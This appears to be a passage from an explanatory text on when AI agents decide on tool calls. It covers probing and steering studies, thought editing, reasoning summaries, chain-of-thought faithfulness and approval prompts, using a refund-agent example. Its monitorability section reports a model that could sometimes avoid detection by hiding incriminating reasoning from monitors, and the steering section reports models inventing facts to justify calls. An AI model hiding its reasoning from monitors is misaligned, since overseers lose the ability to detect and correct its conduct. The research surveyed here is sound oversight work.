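An agent may not need a new thought before every call if earlier thoughts remain useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think*, examined how long a thought supports later actions. They took successful runs in which a 9-billion-parameter model had thought at every step, deleted the thoughts after a chosen step, and left the actions and observations unchanged. At each later step, they had the model generate the next action four times and checked how often it matched the original. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported several.

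Generating actions repeatedly is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure. For an original action $a_j^*$ they calculated $\ell$, the average log-probability the model gave its tokens, first with all the thoughts in the context and then with the later ones deleted:

$$d_j = \ell(a_j^* \mid \text{all thoughts}) - \ell(a_j^* \mid \text{later thoughts deleted})$$

When $d_j$ was small, the model usually still produced the original action. They used this result to trim whole runs. Starting at the second step, their procedure deletes a thought and recalculates the probability of that step's action and every later one. It keeps the deletion only if none of these probabilities drops by more than a set amount. They trained the model on the trimmed runs, then used reinforcement learning to discourage unnecessary thoughts. The table compares this method, RACE, with standard training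 of the same model.

| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens, standard | Reasoning tokens, RACE | Steps without a thought, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 69.7% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 55.7% |
| AppWorld (using simulated apps) | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52.2% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need searches) | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 5.8% |

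Success rates stayed within 1.4 points of standard training, even though the agent acted without generating a thought at more than half of its steps on three of the four benchmarks. On DeepSearch it generated a thought at almost every step, presumably because each search returned text that it could not have anticipated in earlier thoughts.

In 2022, adding thoughts raised success on WebShop by ten points. This is compatible with the RACE result, because the acting-only agent had no thoughts to draw on, whereas an agent trained with RACE still has the ones it wrote earlier. Cutting too much reasoning can lower success, though. In a variant of the training that cut WebShop reasoning to 124 tokens per run, success fell to 46.0%.

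Cheng and colleagues measured how much reasoning an agent can skip without lowering its average success. That average doesn't show whether a skipped thought would have caught a rare mistake. In their reinforcement learning, a thought counts as unnecessary only if the run succeeded and the model would have taken the same action without it.

Most of the shop's customers who report a double charge may well be right. In those runs, the email and the order record make the refund call easy to predict, so the thought before it seems unnecessary. An agent trained on them could learn to refund without thinking first, and would then also refund the customer who had bought two lamps. She got a refund before too, but now the trace would not contain the sentence that showed the mistake.

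## When the model settles on an action

In the lamp case, Thought 2 contains the mistaken conclusion that both charges belong to one order, followed by the choice to refund £40. But the model may have been leaning toward the refund before it generated that sentence. The boundary between analysis and decision would then be somewhere the trace doesn't show, or it might not exist. Researchers have looked for it in the numbers a model computes to produce each token.

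### Probes and steering

To generate a token, a language model passes its context through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer updates a list of numbers, known as activations or the hidden state. The last layer's numbers at the final position become a score for each token in the vocabulary, and software uses these scores to pick the next token. A tool call begins when that token is a special marker that opens a call. This marker clearly separates a thought from a call, but no similar marker shows where analysis turns into decision within a thought.

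Activations can carry information about a choice that has not yet appeared in the text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to extract it. To build one, a researcher records the activations $x$ at one layer and one position in many runs, and labels each run by whether the model went on to call a tool. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

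is close to 1 for runs with a call and close to 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen run with a call above a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUROC means that the activations predict the choice. It does not mean that the model uses the information the probe found. Activation steering tests that by changing the activations. The researcher subtracts the average activations of runs without a call from those of runs with one, which gives a direction $v$, and adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

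$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a call and a negative one away from it. If the push changes what the model does, and a push of similar size in an unrelated direction does not, the original direction has some influence on the choice.

### A choice readable before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks that require the model to choose whether to call a tool. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a question to the user, or an admission that the available tools cannot help. The other benchmark, taken from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that match none of the tools.

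Before either model had generated any reasoning, the probes predicted its choice with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The predictions from before and at the end of the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in a minority of runs.

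Steering then changed the choice in many runs. The table gives the percentage of 100 test cases in which the choice flipped under the strongest steering, with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

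Esakkiraja and colleagues report that their pushes flipped 7 to 79% of cases, though some of the weaker pushes flipped fewer. Pushing the model along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. With reasoning switched off, the push moved Qwen3-4B from not calling a tool to calling one in 29% of When2Call cases, less than half the rate with reasoning.

When steering changed the choice, the written reasoning usually supported the new choice. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

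Two other language models sorted the steered responses into categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model justified the call by making up facts, default values or user wishes in its reasoning. Steering away from a call more often produced long hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model hesitated over whether it also needed the state, and asked the user for more detail instead of searching.

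The flips in these experiments show that the steering direction affects the model's choice, but not that the model had settled on a choice before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model generated its reasoning and answer, so it could have changed the choice at any point.

### Needing a tool and calling it

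Other probes predict whether the model needs a tool rather than whether it will call one. In the four stages, judging that a tool is needed is analysis and calling it is a decision, so a difference between the two inside the model could mark a boundary between those stages.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 sets of tasks, ranging from sums that a model can do unaided to questions about invented facts that it has to look up. They ran each task without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed. A probe on the activations before the first generated token predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

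Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool did not reliably solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Letting the probe choose the response's opening sentence worked better. That sentence stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This method cut tool calls by 38% on average, while accuracy fell by 1.7%.

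Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often four models' tool use failed to match their need for a tool. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and was counted as needing a tool if it failed even once. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. Need and use didn't match on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on many problems it could already solve, while Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39% of all the problems.

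One probe was trained to predict whether a question needed a tool, and another to predict whether the model would call one. The directions the two probes learned were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the question's final token, which feed most directly into the first token of the response. In traces of individual questions, the need probe was usually right, and the mismatch between need and action usually came from the model's action. Forcing or blocking the call according to the need probe cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%. The improvement was smaller on factual questions, where the need probe was weaker.

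Cheng, Fan and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", but "knowing" may be too strong a word. The researchers trained the probe on a record of which questions the model failed, and the model never saw that record. The activations contain clues to a question's difficulty, such as the size of the numbers in a sum, and a classifier with the right labels can learn to use them. The model may not use these clues when it generates a call.

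Their result does suggest that information about whether a tool is needed is distinct from information about the coming call. But both are part of one computation and are present at the same token position, before the response begins, so there is no interval when analysis has finished and decision has not yet started.

### A choice readable only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found the opposite pattern on a different kind of choice. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to choose whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak to correct a mistaken fact or define a term. Speaking was the right choice at only about 13% of the points tested.

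Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

Mendi and Bent also trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for. Before the reasoning, it was right about half the time, against 20% for guessing, and its accuracy fell to about a third by the end. Information about the situation was therefore clearest early in the reasoning, while information about the choice was clearest late. This is the closest of these findings to an analysis stage followed by a decision stage. The situation signal faded gradually, however, and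 the researchers note that the kind of contribution is a property of the conversation, so the probe's early accuracy may show little more than that the model understood the text.

The late rise could also occur because the model has often written out its conclusion by the end of its reasoning, and a probe there may be reading that text. The decision might have formed a sentence or a paragraph earlier. The study sampled only four positions in the reasoning, using 196 examples, so its results can't show when the decision formed.

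Mendi and Bent tested separately whether the reasoning affected the choice. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the choices, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference suggests that the content of the first half had a modest influence. The results also mean that much of the change came from disturbing the format of the reasoning, regardless of its content.

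### Why the findings differ

| Study and condition | Before reasoning | Middle of reasoning | End of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues, calling a tool | Above 0.90 | Early dip, then recovery | Close to 1 |
| Mendi and Bent, speaking or staying silent | 0.664 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.976 |
| Mendi and Bent, same model trained to answer directly | 0.997 | No reasoning | No reasoning |

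The task probably explains much of the difference. Whether to call a tool is often obvious from the prompt. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a capable model will rarely need to reason before declining to call it. Whether to interrupt a conversation is a finer judgement, and the words of the conversation alone predict it poorly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of whether models prepare for tokens they have yet to generate, supports the view that the task matters. It found activations that predicted later tokens on specific tasks, but not in general text.

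Training also affects when a model settles on an action. Mendi and Bent trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to give its choice immediately, without reasoning, and a probe could then read that choice from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The conversations and the underlying model were the same, so a change in training was enough to move the choice from the end of the reasoning to before the first token. Model family cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B, one of the models that choose early, is in the same family.

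The two studies also used different safeguards. In the BFCL benchmark, the cases that call for a tool and the cases that don't come from separate collections, so a probe could partly learn to tell the collections apart. Mendi and Bent warn about this problem. They compared examples within the same kind of situation, measured what the text alone could predict, and chose the layer to probe without looking at the test data. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't describe a text-only comparison, so some of their early signal may be information about the request, which would be present even if the model had not yet settled on an action.

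Mendi and Bent may also have missed a change because of where they placed the probe. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw the predictions weaken about 5% of the way into the reasoning, a point that Mendi and Bent did not sample. Their early result was also less clear-cut on complete conversations than on the short reconstructed ones, because in complete conversations the activations before the reasoning predicted the choice somewhat better than the words did. A model could well settle early on easy cases and late on hard ones, in which case no single position would suit a whole day's customer emails.

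### Which tool, and with what inputs

Besides deciding whether to call a tool, an agent must pick which one and fill in the inputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied the choice of tool. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three example requests, and predicted the tool for a new request by finding the closest average. They also steered models from one tool to another, which switched the call in 56 to 78% of the pairs of tools they tried, across eight models and a list of 15 invented tools. Steering failed on near-synonyms, such as one tool that sends an email and another that sends a message.

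A program that saw only the text of the request identified the needed tool about as well as one that used the model's activations. Being able to read the choice from the activations therefore does not necessarily mean the model has settled on it. Most people could name the right tool for "What is the weather in Tokyo?" without knowing when the model chose it. The steering results show that the activations do more than reflect the topic, but they do not show when the model makes the choice.

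As Wu and colleagues pushed the model harder from one tool towards another, its activations shifted smoothly, but the generated call switched abruptly at a single point. The choice becomes definite only when a token names the tool. Until then, the model has only scores that favour some options over others. Many applications select tokens partly at random, so the same scores can lead to a call on one run and none on the next.

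Inputs were harder to steer. Wu and colleagues tried to change a tool call's city from Tokyo to Paris while keeping the tool the same, and no value changed in 30 trials. They applied the push only at the end of the prompt, so a push at the city's position might have worked. Their experiment provides no evidence that a model settles a call's inputs at the same moment as the tool. In the lamp case, which charge to reverse is one of those inputs.

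Probes can also help find mistakes in a finished call, after the model has generated the tool's name and all the inputs. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) read the activations at the last token of each call. They tested 18 models on BFCL and dropped those that made too many errors. For most of the rest, a probe separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.80, and the probes worked better on larger models. Some wrong calls had plausible but incorrect values, which ordinary software checks tend to miss. Probes trained on some types of error could often detect others.

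Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and the test calls came from short, clean requests. The shop's agent works from an email and an order record. Its refund call follows correctly from its false conclusion about the charges, and a probe for faulty calls might not detect an error in the reasoning before the call.

### The refund and the person at the desk

Suppose the shop ran its agent on a model whose activations it could read. In the second step of the lamp case, the order record is in the context and the model has not yet generated Thought 2. A probe that predicts only whether the agent will call a tool would be of little use here, because the agent might equally make a harmless call to check the delivery records. A probe that predicts which tool the agent will call could distinguish that check from a refund, and might predict the refund before the model wrote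 the mistaken sentence.

The shop could test what such a prediction meant by pairing the same customer email with two versions of the record, one with a single order number on both charges and one with two different numbers. If the probe predicted a refund equally strongly for both, the email alone was probably driving the prediction. If the prediction changed with the record, the activations already reflected some analysis of it. Even a strong early prediction wouldn't show that the refund was inevitable, since the model could still notice the order numbers as it reasoned.

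The shop also couldn't use an early prediction to judge whether the refund was right, because a probe for the choice of tool would give the same result for customers who really were charged twice and should get refunds. The shop needs a warning that the agent's conclusion about the charges is false, and none of these experiments trained a probe to detect that kind of mistake in an agent handling a customer.

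An error probe such as the one Yeats and colleagues tested comes closer, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose 10 refunds in every 1,000 are wrong, and a probe catches 8 of them while also flagging a fifth of the correct ones. A probe with an AUROC in the high 0.80s can achieve roughly those rates. The clerk would receive 206 warnings, 8 of them about wrong refunds. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their warning signal, which flags a call when the request is almost equally close to two tools. Holding back the most doubtful tenth of calls would have stopped 15% to 46% of the wrong ones, depending on the model.

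A person could not use any of these signals directly, because the model generates a thought and a call in seconds and a clerk cannot interpret thousands of activation values. A shop that rents a commercial model usually receives its text but not its activations, so only the provider could run the probe. Software would have to read the signal, hold the call and pass the case to a clerk. A score of 0.8 would not help her much to judge the case. Showing her the two order numbers next to the proposed refund would let her see the mistake, whether or not a probe had flagged it.

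## Reading and editing the model's reasoning

A clerk can read the agent's thoughts, though she cannot interpret its activations. In the lamp case, Thought 2 is the agent's only output between reading the order record and calling the refund tool, and it contains the mistaken conclusion. If she could read and change that thought before the refund call, she could correct the agent's analysis and save the shop £40.

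### Two edited thoughts in a household game

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tried editing an agent's reasoning in one ALFWorld game that it had failed. A person deleted a sentence with no basis in the game from one of the agent's thoughts (Act 17) and added hints to a later one (Act 23). The agent then reasoned and acted in line with the edits and completed the task.

The person changed two thoughts instead of typing the tens of actions it would have taken to play the game herself. Yao and colleagues also argued that editing thoughts works better than editing actions, because changing a few actions may leave the rest of the agent's behaviour as it was. A thought stays in the context and can influence every later step. In their notation, the person replaces the thought $\hat{a}_t$ with her own version, $\hat{a}'_t$, so that the context becomes

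$$c'_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}'_t)$$

and the model generates its next action from $\pi(a \mid c'_{t+1})$. The model itself is the same as before, and only the text it works from has changed.

This is a single example, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study to future work. They do not report how often such edits fail, or whether one of the two edits would have been enough. They printed the failed run beside the edited one, so the person presumably knew where the first attempt had gone wrong. The game also allowed recovery from mistakes, since an agent that had searched the wrong cupboard could still search the right one.

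### The same edit at the refund desk

In the lamp case, the clerk would delete "both charges belong to one order" and write that 2291 and 2304 are separate orders. The model would then probably write to the customer about her two lamps or check the delivery records. The edit makes a refund less likely but does not rule it out, because the customer's email asking for her money is still in the context.

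Editing the thought in time is harder here than in the game. The model generates Thought 2 and the refund call in one pass, so the harness would have to stop it at the end of the thought, show the clerk the text, and restart it from her version. If she edits the thought after the call has run, she changes only what the agent writes next.

The kettle case is even harder, because the thought contains nothing false to delete. The kettle did arrive broken, and broken goods do qualify for a refund. The clerk would have to add the missing fact that the shop has already posted a replacement, which she could only know from the order record.

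In both cases, once the clerk knows enough to rewrite the thought, she also knows enough to refuse the refund, which is simpler and more certain. Editing a thought saves work when the agent has dozens of steps left, as in ALFWorld, but the shop's agent has only one step left that matters.

### What developers can see and change now

To edit thoughts as Yao and colleagues did, a person needs the full text of the reasoning and a way to send back an altered version. The large commercial services have withdrawn both. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic says the summaries prevent misuse, and no setting now returns the original text.

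Anthropic's servers use the encrypted copy of the reasoning, called a signature, to check that Claude generated it and to reconstruct the original for the next step. If a developer writes new text into an empty thinking field, the servers ignore it. Anthropic also requires developers to return earlier thinking unaltered and warns that a request with a rebuilt message will fail.

On seven recent Claude models, the check also covers the text before the thinking. If a developer changes the instructions, the tool descriptions or an earlier message, all the thinking after that point fails the check, and the service may reject the request. So the clerk can't correct the agent by rewriting the order record that the agent has already reasoned about. Newer Claude models also reject prefilling, in which a developer writes the opening words of the model's response. On several of them, asking the model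 to repeat its reasoning in its reply may lead to a refusal.

These checks plausibly benefit the shop too, because they stop malicious software between the shop and the model from altering a thought, just as they stop the clerk.

OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning, which it describes as opaque. Developers receive an identifier or an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of the 148 tokens the model generated were reasoning that did not appear in its final message. Codex still shows a summary of the reasoning.

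The full text of the model's reasoning is still available from models that developers can run themselves. OpenAI asks services that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the raw reasoning by default (*How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*).

| | Claude | OpenAI's hosted models | gpt-oss, run by the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the shop can read | A summary, or nothing | A summary at most | All of it |
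| Editing a thought | Ignored or rejected | No original text to edit | Possible |
| Stopping the agent and adding a message | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Interrupting, adding a message and restarting

A person can still stop the agent, because the harness belongs to the shop and the model can't move money without it. She can then add her own message. Both companies give similar instructions for continuing a conversation: send back everything the model produced, unchanged, and append a new user message. With Claude, that message must also include a result for every tool call the model has made. The clerk's harness could return a result with her refusal of the refund and a note that the customer had bought two lamps.

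The clerk's message puts the same fact into the context as an edited thought would, but the model receives it as a correction from a person rather than as its own conclusion. The mistaken thought also stays in the context, followed by the correction. Yao and colleagues argued that editing does more than a message about goals because it can alter what the model treats as true, but they did not compare the two methods.

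A developer can remove old reasoning in bulk. On recent OpenAI models, one setting leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic has a similar option for clearing old thinking. So after an interruption, the shop could continue without Thought 2 but keep the order lookup and its result.

Restarting discards the whole context, which suits a long run that has gone wrong in several places. But it doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and the model may reach the same conclusion from the same email and record. The clerk would need to change the instructions, for example by requiring the agent to compare order numbers before it refunds a duplicate charge.

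### Reading speed

Even when the full text is available, there may be too much of it to read. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens in one response. If the clerk reads 240 words a minute, a fairly normal pace for an adult, and a token is about three quarters of a word, she reads about five tokens a second. Commercial models commonly generate dozens of tokens a second, so she would usually fall behind.

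| Reasoning | Model, at 50 tokens a second | Clerk, at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 6 seconds | About 1 minute |
| 2,700 tokens | 54 seconds | About 8 minutes |
| 20,000 tokens | Under 7 minutes | About 1 hour |

The middle row is roughly how much reasoning the agent in the RACE experiments wrote for one simulated shopping task before its developers trained it to think less. A refund needs less, but even at 300 tokens each, the reasoning for 200 refunds a day would take the clerk about three hours to read, which may be as long as it took her to issue them herself.

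A summary is quicker to read. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary of Thought 2 might be "The customer was charged twice, so I will refund £40". That would leave out the claim about the order numbers, the only part the clerk could check against the record.

Some recent Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching, separate from their reasoning. Each appears immediately before a tool call and describes what the model has just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, a coding agent reports that the program never refreshes an expired token, then that it is editing a file to fix this. The first sentence is analysis and the second is decision, so a progress update has almost the form a clerk would want. For the lamps, it might be "Both charges are for one order. Refunding the second."

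The shop can't rely on getting an update, though. The model can skip any update, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls. On most of these models, the developer also has to switch the text on. Even a good update is useful only if the harness waits for the clerk to read it.

Because software can read at the model's pace, a developer can have a second model scan the first one's reasoning and pass doubtful cases to a person. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes similar monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. That monitoring looks for signs that the model is pursuing something it shouldn't, so it would probably not flag an unintended mistake about two lamps. A shop that wanted to catch mistaken refunds would have to build its own check using only the summary.

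### Whether the reasoning drives the action

A thought is useful to the clerk only if it is connected to what the agent does. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer or action. If Thought 2 only explains a refund the model would have made anyway, correcting the thought won't stop the refund. There is some reason to worry about this, because models in the steering experiments described earlier often made up reasons for tool calls that researchers had pushed them into.

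Reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. Yao and colleagues checked 50 correct ReAct runs on HotpotQA by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% for chain of thought.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much an answer depends on individual steps. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and checked how confident the model still was in the correct answer. For confidence, they used the gap between the model's score for the best correct token and its score for the best wrong one, divided by a constant so that they could compare models. With $LD$ for that gap, their measure is

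$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the error reduces the gap from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A value near zero means the step made little difference, and a negative value means the model became more confident in the right answer after the researchers damaged its reasoning.

They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school arithmetic problems, Llama and DeepSeek both scored above 96, so their answers depended heavily on the written steps. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3, DeepSeek 20.6 and Gemma −52.5. Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right, so its written logic apparently did not produce its answers. Errors had the most effect 70 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, for instance at the fifth of six steps in the arithmetic problems. Later errors had little effect or even helped.

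None of these models was using tools, and all three are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Ye and colleagues also cut off the later steps, so the models couldn't recover from an error, whereas an agent might notice and correct it. But the models differed on the same puzzles, which suggests that a shop would have to test its own agent before assuming that the agent's reasoning drives its actions.

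The shop could use thought editing as the test. On a copy of the lamp case with no real money attached, it could replace the false conclusion in Thought 2 with a true one, run the agent many times, and count how often the agent still called the refund tool. If the refunds mostly stopped, a clerk who corrected the thought could expect to change the outcome. If they continued, the model was probably responding to the customer's email, and her edit would be of little use. The shop could only run this test on a model whose reasoning it can edit.

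### Monitorability

Monitorability is how well a person or program can tell from a model's reasoning that the model is doing something wrong. The reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful, as long as it contains enough signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this way of monitoring AI agents as valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, it could sometimes avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that do not depend on reading its reasoning.

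OpenAI also qualified the finding. Most of the evidence came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and in its wider tests Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding one line of reasoning inside another, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The statement covers only GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI now recommends a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work.

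The decline matters less for the shop than for a company worried about sabotage, because an agent that has misread two charges isn't trying to conceal anything, and its mistake may well appear in its reasoning. But a refund needs little reasoning, so the model may not write down its conclusion at all.

### Reasoning without text

Some researchers are removing the written thoughts. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to reason in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and to use text only for tool calls, observations and final answers.

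In TAC-CoT, the model does not turn its last layer's numbers into tokens while it reasons. A small extra layer transforms the numbers into a new vector and feeds it straight back in. Three of these vectors replace each written thought. The software then compares the model's score for making a tool call with its score for giving an answer. If the tool call scores higher, the model writes the call as ordinary text, receives the result and produces three more vectors. A run takes the form

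$$(C^{(1)}, u^{(1)}, o^{(1)}, \dots, C^{(k)}, a)$$

where each $C$ is a group of vectors, $u$ a tool call, $o$ an observation and $a$ the answer.

Do and colleagues started from runs with written reasoning. During training, a helper program had to reconstruct that reasoning from the vectors, which pushed the model to encode its content in them. They also trained the model so that its internal state just before the answer matched that of a version that reasoned in text. They discarded the helper after training. A shop could in principle keep such a program and use it to translate the vectors for a clerk, but its output would be a reconstruction, so it would again be unclear whether it was faithful.

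The table compares TAC-CoT with agents that Do and colleagues trained on the same runs but left to reason in text. Both kinds of agent could use tools. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks, and each pass through the model produces one token or one vector.

| Model | Reasoning | Maths accuracy | Maths passes | Question-answering accuracy | Question-answering passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
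| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Text | 48.4% | 104 | 42.4% | 283 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Vectors | 53.9% | 42 | 45.8% | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Text | 53.4% | 76 | 51.1% | 245 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Vectors | 59.2% | 35 | 53.1% | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | Text | 68.5% | 110 | 58.5% | 244 |
| Qwen3-4B | Vectors | 74.5% | 40 | 60.6% | 42 |

The vector versions were more accurate in every case and needed far fewer passes. The time savings were smaller, with the vector versions running 2.3 times faster on maths and 2.4 times faster on question answering. Do and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain to shorter reasoning, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. In a separate test without tools, accuracy rose steadily as they replaced more of the written steps.

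The models were small and the tasks short, and the researchers acknowledge that longer runs still need testing. Still, the results show that an agent can alternate between reasoning and tool calls without writing any thoughts. A developer could prefer this because it is cheaper to run and, at this scale, more accurate.

Larger models may be moving somewhat in the same direction. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it produces each token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures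 Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

TAC-CoT has a clearer internal boundary than a written thought, because the choice between calling a tool and answering always comes after the third vector. Software could pause the agent there, but the model wouldn't yet have written which tool it will use or with what inputs, and a clerk could read only the email and the results so far.

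If the shop's agent worked this way, the trace of the lamp case would not include Thought 2, and an auditor would find it harder to explain the mistake. The clerk could still catch the mistake if the harness showed her the two order numbers and the proposed refund before it ran the call, since all of these would be in plain text.

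## The pause between a tool call and its execution

The model can only request a refund, and the shop's harness has to send the money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract between the developer's application and the model. The harness can therefore ask the clerk to approve or reject a proposed refund before it sends any money.

In the lamp case, generation ends once the model has named the refund tool and the charge of 5 May. The harness compares the call with the shop's rules, then runs it, refuses it or puts it to a person. The single line that ran the call in the earlier sketch of the loop becomes:

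```
for each tool call in output:
    if the rules forbid it:       result = "refused"
    else if the rules allow it:   result = run(tool call)
    else:                         # an approval prompt
        answer = ask(clerk, tool call)
        if answer is yes:         result = run(tool call)
        else:                     result = "refused by staff" + her note
    context = context + result
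```

The shop can hold an ordinary tool call for as long as it likes, so the clerk could answer the next morning and the model would continue from the same record.

The pause clearly separates two of the four stages, decision and implementation. The call already contains the tool and its inputs, so the decision is complete, but implementation has not begun. This is true even if the model's thoughts don't reflect its actual reasoning, or if nobody can read them, as with an agent that reasons in vectors.

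### A veto on a finished choice

An approval prompt puts the refund at level 5 of Sheridan's ten-point scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. By the time the clerk sees the prompt, the agent has already worked out whether the shop owes the customer money, how much, and which charge to reverse. If she refuses, the agent chooses again and may send her another prompt.

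In the lamp case, a basic prompt would be a request to approve a £40 refund for the 5 May charge. That request looks sound because the false claim about the orders is in Thought 2, not the call. The kettle prompt would look just as sound.

The pause gives the clerk enough time to judge the refund. Whether she has enough information depends on what the shop puts in the prompt.

| | Prompt with the call only | Prompt with the order record |
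|---|---|---|
| Proposed refund | £40, charge of 5 May | £40, charge of 5 May |
| Orders shown | None | 3 May: order 2291, one lamp. 5 May: order 2304, one lamp |
| What the clerk must do to find the error | Open the customer's account and repeat the analysis | Compare two numbers |

The shop could also make the analysis part of the call. Anthropic advises developers who are extracting a decision from a model's prose to make that decision a tool input instead. The refund tool could require a reason and, for a duplicate charge, the order number of each payment. The model would then have to supply two different order numbers or a false one, and the harness could check them against the shop's records before involving the clerk. This works only for mistakes the shop has anticipated. Checking order numbers would not catch the kettle refund, which needs a check for replacements already sent.

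### Permission rules by type of tool

A clerk who had to approve every call would spend much of her day approving order lookups. A harness can avoid this by applying different rules to different tools. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It did not ask before reading or searching files.

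The shop could let its order lookup run freely and require consent for refunds. That would put information acquisition near the top of the ten-point scale and action implementation at level 5, so the shop would again be choosing a level for each stage, as Parasuraman and colleagues intended. The rules would also distinguish reading from paying, which the ReAct formalism does not.

Permission rules apply to tools, though, and the model uses no tool to draw a conclusion or choose an action. The shop can therefore set automation levels only for acquisition and implementation. The agent does the analysis and makes the decision in Thought 2 without anyone's approval.

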